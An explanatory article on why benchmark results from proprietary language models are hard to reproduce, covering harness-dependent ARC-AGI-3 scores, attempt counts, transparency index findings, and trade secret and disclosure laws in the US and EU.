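# Reproducibility and secrecy in evaluating proprietary language models

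## What reproducing a language-model result requires, and what companies keep secret

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest ones, sell access to them, and announce each new model's exam results, mathematical proofs and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule). They mostly keep the models private, along with the data and methods used to build them. Scientists usually check a surprising result by having someone else repeat it. With a private model, outsiders can repeat only part of the work and have to trust the company about the rest. Which parts they can repeat depends on details that companies tend to put in footnotes, if they publish them at all.

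A claim from 2026 shows how much a score can depend on those details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model of that name, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games. Both scores are correct, but ARC Prize ran the model inside different software for each.

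### What it takes to repeat one score

A stranger who wanted to get the 99.9% again would need nine things, and has only some of them.

| What a repeat needs | What outsiders have in this case |
|---|---|
| The model: its weights, or a snapshot (a dated version that the provider says it will not change) | Paid use through OpenAI's servers, no download |
| The prompts, the text that the tester gives the model | ARC Prize's public test code |
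| The system prompt, instructions that come before the user's text | A warning from OpenAI that it can differ between the tests and ChatGPT |
| The harness, the software, tools and instructions around the model | Public code, which passes along stored reasoning that only OpenAI can read |
| Sampling settings, which govern how the system picks each word from the model's probabilities | Partial control at best |
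| Test-time compute, the computing power spent on answering | The effort setting ("high") and the cost ($18,817) |
| The number of attempts | One run at each of six effort settings |
| The test items | 25 public games; the scored ones are secret |
| The grading rules | A published formula that compares the model's moves with those of human players |

The harness explains the gap of 37 points. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense a long history to make room. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that these features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. For Astra, the harness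 matters more than reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness.

Many news outlets set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, because the standard harness puts all companies on the same footing and the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's tools. That seems right, but it does mean that "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is an incomplete statement until someone names the harness. (The score itself soon stopped being unusual: by November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.)

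The number of attempts behind a score probably deserves more attention than it gets. According to OpenAI's footnote, its scores are the maximum at any effort setting, so the 99.9% is the best of six results. The other five lie between 96.7% and 98.6%, so reporting the maximum raises Astra's score only a little here. But ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run and not average, so outsiders can't tell how much a score would change on a second run. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low reasoning (17.5%), which could be a real property of the model or chance in a single run. Anthropic, according to Digital Applied (2026), averaged its scores for Claude Fable 5 over five trials. Cost is one reason to do only one run. The same ARC Prize policy caps a run at $10,000, and every Astra run in ARC Prize's table cost more than that.

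The prompt can also change a score by several points. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports the model's scores on the same trivia questions with three kinds of prompt and the same weights. GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example, and 71.2% with several.

Grading rules can matter as much as the other items on the list. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, yet R&D World (2026) reports scores of 84.3 for Fable 5 and 88.0 for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Fable 5 is the version for the general public, and a safety filter hands some of its tasks to a weaker model partway through. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a test of the next version, gives a score of 85.02% if tasks finished by the weaker model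 count as successes and 79.03% if they don't.

### How companies make a model, and what hiding each part costs

A model's architecture is the plan of its calculations, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they connect. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in those calculations that training adjusts, and there are often many billions of them. In pretraining, a company adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, it adjusts them further, using a smaller set of chosen examples or people's ratings of the model's answers, to bring out a particular kind of behaviour.

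Without the weights, an outsider cannot run the model independently of the company or keep a copy for later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers compared in 2023. OpenAI has since retired both, so nobody can rerun the comparison. Most methods for measuring a model's confidence also rely on the probability it assigns to each possible answer, which an outsider with only text output cannot see.

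When a company keeps its pretraining data secret, outsiders cannot check whether the data contain the test questions. OpenAI checked the data for its 2023 model GPT-4 and found that parts of BIG-bench, a public benchmark, had accidentally been included, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. That was the correct response, but readers' only evidence of the check and its thoroughness is a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

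When a company keeps its fine-tuning secret, a high score could reflect broad ability or extensive practice on similar tests. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-4 specifically for the human exams it took. It also reports that the model did equally well on the exams' multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning with human ratings, and concludes that the ability came mostly from pretraining. Another team could test this only with a copy of the model from before that fine-tuning.

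Architecture and training compute help explain why one model beats another. If companies keep both secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the stronger model has a better design or was trained with more compute.

### Reproduction and replication

Computer scientists distinguish between reproducing and replicating a result, but they have not always agreed on which word means which. The usual reference is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team has *reproduced* a result when it obtains the same measurement with the same procedure and measuring system, under the same operating conditions. For computer experiments, this means using the original authors' code and data. A team has *replicated* a result when it obtains the same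 result with materials it developed completely independently. Before May 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round, so an older "replicated" badge means what ACM now calls reproduction.

Commercial models fit neither definition well. Reproduction requires the same system under the same conditions, and a researcher who sends a question to a company's server cannot confirm either. The company may have changed the model, the hidden instructions or the hardware since the original study. Even an unchanged model often gives different answers to an identical question. Replication requires independent materials, but the model, the most important part of the experiment, is still the one the first team used. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they tried to repeat published software-engineering studies, and they used the two terms interchangeably in *Reflections on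 the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*.

Snapshots are supposed to make results easier to reproduce. OpenAI promises not to change a "pinned" model in ways that affect its output, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown how well this promise holds in practice. A snapshot is also available only as long as the company keeps it running.

Reproduction and replication are still worth distinguishing. A team that reruns the original code on the same snapshot is attempting a reproduction, with a caveat about the server. A team that writes its own prompts and test questions and finds a consistent result has replicated the claim about the model. Replicating the model itself would mean training a new one from scratch, which requires a recipe that is public or easy to guess.

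### Degrees of access

Models range from ones that anyone can take apart to ones that nobody outside the company has touched:

- A *fully open model* comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training).
- An *open-weight model* is one that people can download and run, though its training data may still be secret. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example.
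- A *closed model* is available only through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), a channel through which a customer's software sends text to the company's servers and gets text back.
- An *unreleased model* runs only for its developer, and sometimes for chosen partners.

People often confuse the first two by calling both "open source". Sapkota, Raza and Karkee (2025) set out to separate the terms in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility*, but still give Meta's Llama as an example of each.

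Companies with closed models keep more than the weights secret. Michaelov and colleagues describe a closed model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and gives out text, possibly with several components in between, such as a system prompt, filters, web search, and sometimes more than one language model. A tester measures the combined output of all these components. They add that companies' APIs offer some control over sampling but no setting that makes the output fully repeatable.

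A company can also offer the same weights at two levels of access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with Fable 5.1 for general use and extra safeguards around biology and cybersecurity. Such safeguards hinder outside testing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the previous version because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. A benchmark loses much of its value once its questions get into training data.

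Much of what companies hold back is legally a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training recipe fits this definition well, because rivals could copy it if they had it and customers can use the product without seeing it.

### How the field closed

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first prominent language model to come with an argument for withholding it. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* described a model with 1.5 billion parameters and announced that the company would withhold the weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper, and acknowledged that some researchers had the means to reproduce the work. The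 digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was correct, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

What followed was a staged release, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had replicated GPT-2 independently, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the episode, record. They concluded that obscurity was no longer a workable defence, because motivated people could rebuild the model anyway. So the secrecy lasted nine months, and outsiders got past part of it by replication in the strict sense. The training data stayed mostly private: OpenAI published a subset in May. (Sapkota and colleagues list GPT-2 as a model released with its training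 data, which OpenAI's own post contradicts.)

OpenAI published the design of GPT-3 but not the model itself. Brown and colleagues give the number of parameters, the number of layers, and two basic training settings, batch size and learning rate, for eight sizes of the model. The largest has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers. Customers could use the model only through an API, which OpenAI (2020) launched that June. The company gave three reasons: sales would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, and it could cut off people who misused an API but could not recall a published model. The last reason is hard to dispute. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. OpenAI also told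 customers that it was "constantly upgrading" the technology behind the API, which helps people building products but makes experiments harder to repeat.

With the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI also stopped describing its model's design in detail. It disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models), trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It did not disclose the model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In a Verge interview quoted on downes.ca, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called these reasons "self evident".

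Safety and competition justify different degrees of secrecy. A company worried about safety can still show the details to vetted researchers, and OpenAI did say it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on the trade-off. Worry about competitors is a reason to tell as few people as possible. OpenAI never specified which reason applied to which omission.

One of the main scientific results in the GPT-4 Technical Report is a prediction of the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of far smaller models, where C is the training compute and a, b and c are constants. The prediction was accurate. But the published chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, and OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code. Readers can therefore see that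 the curve fits, but they cannot refit it or use it to work out how much computing power GPT-4 took.

People could at least buy access to GPT-4 and test it. In 2026 companies also announced results, most prominently in mathematics, from models they had not released. ARC Prize tests some models before launch, but its policy is to publish those scores no later than 30 days after the public release, which sets no deadline for a model that is never released.

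## How much developers disclose, and what trade secret law protects

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other American universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much each discloses about its main model. Foundation models include image generators as well as language models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

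### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Each of the 100 indicators is a pass-or-fail question, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model (data, human labour, computing power), 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover how people get it and use it. In the latest round, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seven companies filed reports on their own practices. Six others did not, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately, agreed on 89.4% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a chance to reply, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

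| Company and model | Weights public? | 2025 score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 | +31 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | No | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | 46 | −5 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | No | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 | Not scored in 2024 |
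| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney, V7 | No | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |

These were the companies' main models in May 2025, so the details are now old. The 2025 edition came out on 9 December 2025, and a 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared yet.

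Companies disclose least about their training data. On the five questions about what the data contain, the average company scores 15%, and eight of the 13 score zero. Average scores are only slightly higher for how much people use the model (25%), the computing power that went into it (26%) and its impact (29%). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, calls the whole industry opaque on these four topics. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, get no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

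Twelve of the 13 companies published scores for their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that would let outsiders run the same tests. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Only IBM described its training data in enough detail for someone else to replicate it.

### What the scores can and cannot show

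Much of the 17-point fall in a year comes from changes in the Index. The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, as *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains. For 2025, the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, made 36 by altering, merging or splitting old ones, and kept nine unchanged. Some became harder to pass. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically worked on after pretraining.

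The set of companies also changed. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 dropped out, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI joined with an average score of about 22. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average. That average combines large gains by IBM and Writer with very large losses by Meta and Mistral.

Transparency scores also depend on whether companies file their own reports. In 2023 the researchers relied on what was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to file reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise in scores. The share of invited companies that agreed to file a report then fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2025 companies that filed their own reports scored about twice as high as the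 others, partly because they could disclose information that no search would have found.

Even so, some of the decline is real, because companies stopped disclosing certain facts. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), but it gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral is a special case, because the Index scored one of its open-weight models in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

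A company can score high even if outsiders can't reproduce its results. Every indicator is worth one point, so publishing the terms of use counts as much as publishing the weights. Writer scored 72 with a closed model, which outsiders can test only as long as Writer keeps it running. DeepSeek scored 32, but anyone with enough hardware can download R1 and rerun a benchmark on it years from now. A company can also earn some points by explaining that it lacks certain information and naming the supplier that has it. None of the 100 indicators covers how many attempts a company made before reporting a benchmark score. For someone trying to repeat a result, the few indicators on weights, code, prompts and test overlap are more useful than the total score.

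### Why companies keep secrets

Developers most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the Index the same answer, that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the argument at more length in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing against a California disclosure law. The company argues that a model is only as good as its data, so developers spend heavily on finding good sources that their rivals are not using. A rival who learned of such a source could use it too.

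This is plausible, at least for specific sources. IBM passed all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM puts the cost of building its Granite model at about $10 million, and it sells to businesses, which have more reason than ordinary consumers to ask what a model contains. OpenAI or xAI would probably lose more by disclosing as much. Wan and colleagues note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five companies in the Index that belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

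Another worry is distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. The rival needs many answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and can collect the answers as a paying customer. Distillation is therefore a good reason to hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI does, or to limit bulk use, but it is hardly a reason to keep the size of the training data secret.

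The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold a model's weights, as OpenAI argued about GPT-3. It is also a reason to withhold the details of some tests, such as those that measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is not a reason to withhold the prompts for a mathematics test.

Google gives the Index two security arguments for withholding information. The first is that an attacker who knew which data sources Google uses could plant harmful text in them. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from spotting a source that has already been poisoned, and Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, counts this among the public's reasons for wanting disclosure. The second is that facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. Google declines to state its training compute because that number, combined with the model's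 size and a summary of its data, could help others work out its approach. This concern is fair, but competitors are the people best placed to use such a combination, and Google itself puts trade secrets ahead of security in its explanation. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google, describe how they protect their weights from theft, so companies can evidently disclose something about security without undermining it.

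Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training data, though neither Anthropic's stock sentence nor Google's list mentions them. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company that expects to be sued has an interest in saying little, but writers and artists have just as strong an interest in finding out whether it used their work, so the lawsuits explain the secrecy better than they justify it.

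Hardly any of these reasons apply to the details of an ordinary evaluation, such as the prompts, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. Disclosing the number of attempts, for example, would not let a rival build the model or give a copyright holder grounds to sue. The amount of test-time compute is a little more sensitive, since it gives some idea of what the model costs to run. Harnesses are more sensitive still, because a good one can be valuable. Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI published those settings itself. Only the test questions have a strong case for secrecy, and they are kept out of training data to protect the benchmark, not the company. When a company leaves out the number of attempts, it is probably because the number would make the score less impressive or because nobody asked for it.

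### What counts as a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets the federal test for a trade secret. Almost any business or technical information can qualify if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

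The European Union's Directive 2016/943 sets much the same test, with three separate conditions: the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be reasonably protected. A combination can be secret under the directive even if every part of it is well known. This suits training recipes, since much of the skill is in choosing how to combine the parts. Both laws are still in force, and EU countries apply the directive through their own national laws.

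A well-guarded training recipe passes either test easily, but general descriptions are less likely to pass. Hattingh points out that secrecy is easier to claim for "nuts and bolts" information, because a competitor can act on it directly. By that standard, a harness or a carefully designed set of prompts might qualify, but an attempt count probably would not, since it is hard to say what a competitor would do with it.

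Both laws protect information that qualifies as a trade secret only against people who acquire, use or reveal it wrongfully, for example by theft or by breaking a confidentiality agreement. They do not forbid the owner to publish it. Unless a company has promised a supplier to keep the information confidential, it has chosen secrecy and could reverse that choice.

These laws also don't stop outsiders from working out trade secrets for themselves. The American act says that reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper means, and the directive lets people observe, study and test a product on the market. But a company's terms of use may forbid some kinds of testing, so a researcher who complies with trade secret law can still break a contract.

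An owner who sues also has to show that somebody took the secret. xAI sued OpenAI over information that it said former employees had taken with them. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a federal judge in California dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used anything confidential.

### Laws that require disclosure

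Governments can require companies to publish some information they would prefer to keep secret. The EU and California both do this for AI, but their laws treat trade secrets quite differently.

The EU AI Act requires any company that offers a "general-purpose AI model" (roughly, a foundation model) in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it, following a template from the EU's AI Office. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. A company can list its main data collections and describe the rest in general terms. It must also give the AI Office fuller technical documentation on request, which the Office must keep confidential.

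These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties were due to follow on 2 August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise scores in future editions of the Index. This is likely, since they wrote the 2025 indicators to match the template. (Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the EU's code of practice for these companies.) Readers would then know more about where the data came from, but they still could not rebuild the dataset or search it for a test question.

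California's AB 2013 makes no exception for trade secrets, which is a large part of why it was challenged in court. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the 12 topics a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law does not define how much detail is enough. It also sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

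OpenAI's summary shows how little a company may post. It covers OpenAI's systems together and sorts the data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. It also says that collection began around 2018. The summary is too general to show whether a particular benchmark was in the data for a particular model.

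xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. Its complaint, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, described its datasets and the ways it uses them as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court decided in 1984, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, that a trade secret can count as property. xAI argues that forced publication is either an outright seizure of its secrets or a regulation so harmful that it amounts to one. To judge the second claim, a court weighs the economic damage to the owner, the purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information private when it invested in it.

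Hattingh doubts that AB 2013 requires xAI to reveal any of its secrets, because a company can say that it filters its data without saying how. xAI's strongest argument is probably about expectations, since the law also covers models released before it was enacted.

xAI also told the court that consumers are much more interested in how a model performs than in the datasets behind it. But people judge performance largely by benchmark scores, and those mean less if the model has already seen the questions. Several AI researchers and two organisations made a related argument to the appeals court in July 2026. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination. They are right, though a high-level summary would rarely reveal it either. The vaguer the summaries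 that California accepts, the weaker xAI's claim to be losing secrets, and the less researchers can learn from them.

xAI also objects on free speech grounds, arguing that the law forces it to speak and that courts should apply their strictest test. The Knight Institute filed its own brief, and its summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should be lenient with laws that make companies give accurate information about their products. The free speech claim could matter more than the trade secret claim, because a win for xAI would also threaten other disclosure laws, including those unrelated to AI.

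On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 for xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported, but suspending a law requires more than a possibility. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, so the law was still in force.

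SB 53, another California law, in force since January 2026, avoids much of this conflict by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophes, meaning events with many deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but the company makes the initial decision about what counts as secret. Sokhansanj points out that the state also leaves trade secrets out of its own public reports. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law about catastrophic risks, exempts trade secrets too.

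None of these laws requires a company to publish the prompts, harness, sampling settings or number of attempts behind a benchmark score. They also don't require it to give researchers access to a model or keep an old snapshot running. Researchers have to rely on what the company volunteers or what the benchmark's operator provides. ARC Prize, for example, publishes its own test code and the cost of each run.

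## Which conclusions can be drawn from a model nobody else can inspect

Secrecy weakens some conclusions more than others. If a closed model writes a program, anyone can run it to see whether it works, regardless of how the company trained the model. But secrecy makes it harder to establish that the model's programs work 80% of the time, or that they work because the company trained the model on a lot of code. Michaelov and colleagues divide research on language models by what the researcher is trying to establish, and assess whether a closed model is good enough for each goal.

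| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: showing that a system can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: measuring how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the company solves the versioning problem | Yes |
| Comparison: measuring how models differ | Only in principle, if it also solves the credit assignment problem | Yes |
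| Explaining behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle, if it also solves the information restriction problem | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may take the training data or code too |

"Only in principle" means that a company could make the research reliable by changing what it offers outsiders, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that offers enough.

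### Three problems with closed models

Closed models often change while keeping the same name, so a published score may no longer describe the model that now has that name. Michaelov and colleagues call this the *versioning problem*. When they wrote, "GPT-4o" could mean any of three dated versions, and OpenAI could change which one customers got by default. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two researchers can get different behaviour from the same product on the same day. Even a fixed version can behave differently on other hardware or with its weights rounded to fewer digits, and companies rarely disclose these details.

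Companies also retire models. Nearly a hundred papers had used OpenAI's code-writing model Codex when the company announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue the model, according to the European Open Source AI Index. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* describes how researchers revising a paper before publication could no longer reproduce their own first results, probably because the provider had changed the model.

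To solve the versioning problem, a company would have to let researchers choose an exact version, keep that version available for a reasonable time, and give them some reason to trust both promises. Snapshots partly meet these requirements. Researchers can help by reporting the version and date of their tests, so that readers know not to expect the same behaviour from a different version or at a much later date. This help is limited, because even a matching version name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

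The *credit assignment problem* is that outsiders cannot tell which part of a product is responsible for what it does. If a chatbot gets a long multiplication right, the language model may have learned arithmetic, or the product may have passed the problem to a calculator. The user sees the same answer either way. Hidden system prompts and filters cause the same difficulty, so a researcher who compares two chatbots is comparing two bundles of software. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate how much the software around a model can matter.

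A company could solve this by selling access to the bare language model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Otherwise, researchers can still compare whole products if the versions stay fixed, and say which one does better but not why. That is probably enough for someone deciding which product to buy, but not for someone who wants to know whether one company has found a better way to train models.

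The *information restriction problem* is that a closed model returns only text, and many tests need more. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the next word. The model's top choice would reveal little, because both words are unlikely.

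Asking the model directly which ending makes more sense is a different test, because it also requires skill at answering questions. Earlier research suggests that this format favours large and heavily fine-tuned models, so it could make closed models look better than they are relative to open-weight ones. Asking a model how confident it is does not solve the problem either, because the number it writes may not match the probabilities it computes. Some APIs return a few probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no API since those for GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs, that gives the probability of whichever word a researcher chooses.

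Explaining a model's internal workings requires access to the network itself. Researchers look for the particular calculations that produce a behaviour, then alter them to see whether the behaviour changes. Even a perfectly stable API that gave out every probability would not allow this. A company can do such experiments on its own closed model and publish them, but nobody outside can repeat them.

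Outsiders can conclude even less about an unreleased model than about a closed model on sale. They can ask the model on sale new questions and measure how it performs that day. For an unreleased model, they have only the outputs the company decides to publish, so they can draw only the conclusions in the first two rows of the table.

### One success and the success rate

One solved problem refutes the claim that no AI system can solve problems of that kind, even if the company retires the system the next day. What else the success proves can depend on the system's training data. Rogers (2023), in *closed ai models make bad baselines*, gives the example of reports that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. This looked surprising for a language model, but much less so if its training text contained many chess games, which outsiders could not check.

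The value of a checkable solution doesn't depend on where it came from. In *Don't black box your research*, an editorial in *Patterns*, Alvarado and Hufton (2026) cite a distinction from a tutorial by Dunn and colleagues. A model is "on the data path" if the study's data pass through it, for example when it sorts thousands of images into categories. It is "off the data path" if it only produces something the study then uses, such as analysis code. Later readers need the model to repeat the image sorting, but they may not need it if it only wrote the code, because researchers can test the code carefully and archive it.

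Neither an existence proof nor a checked solution shows how often the model succeeds. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem on only 2% of tries therefore has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 tries (1 − 0.98^200).

| Chance of success on each try | At least one success in 1 try | In 10 tries | In 200 tries |
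|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A company that tries a task 200 times will almost certainly have a success to announce, whether its model works half the time or one time in 50. Someone who hears only about the success cannot tell which of these models the company has. A user would typically need one or two tries with the better model, but 35 tries with the worse one to have an even chance of a success.

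The company has not disclosed how many tries it made or how many succeeded, and these two numbers would do the most to settle the matter. Four successes in 200 tries would suggest a success rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. One success in a single try would suggest a much higher rate, but the 95% confidence interval would extend down to 2.5%.

The company should also say how it decided when to stop testing. Suppose its researchers keep trying until something works and then report "one success in n tries". If the true rate is 2%, the reported rates would average about 8%, because a few early successes pull the average up.

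The count of tries has to include often-forgotten failures, such as runs with earlier prompts or an earlier harness. The number of different problems the company tried also matters. A success rate of 2% over 50 problems could mean that the model has a 2% chance on each problem, or that it always solves one and never solves the other 49. In the second case, more tries would waste money, and applying the formula above to the average would give a far too optimistic answer for most of the problems. A count for each problem would distinguish the two cases. The test-time compute for each try would show how much compute a success takes.

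These demands are not unusual. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language processing, tells reviewers to look out for papers that present the "best" results from an unknown number of trials. It lists this next to p-hacking, which means trying many analyses until one looks significant.

How much a low success rate matters depends on how hard the answers are to check. If a computer can check every answer quickly, a model that gets four of 200 answers right may be very useful, since the user doesn't have to read the 196 failures. If an expert has to read each answer, finding the four successes could take more work than they are worth. So a company that announces one success should also say who or what picked it out from the rest.

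Publishing every count would be better than leaving outsiders to guess, but they would still have to trust the company's records unless they could run the same version of the model themselves.

### What researchers do with weights

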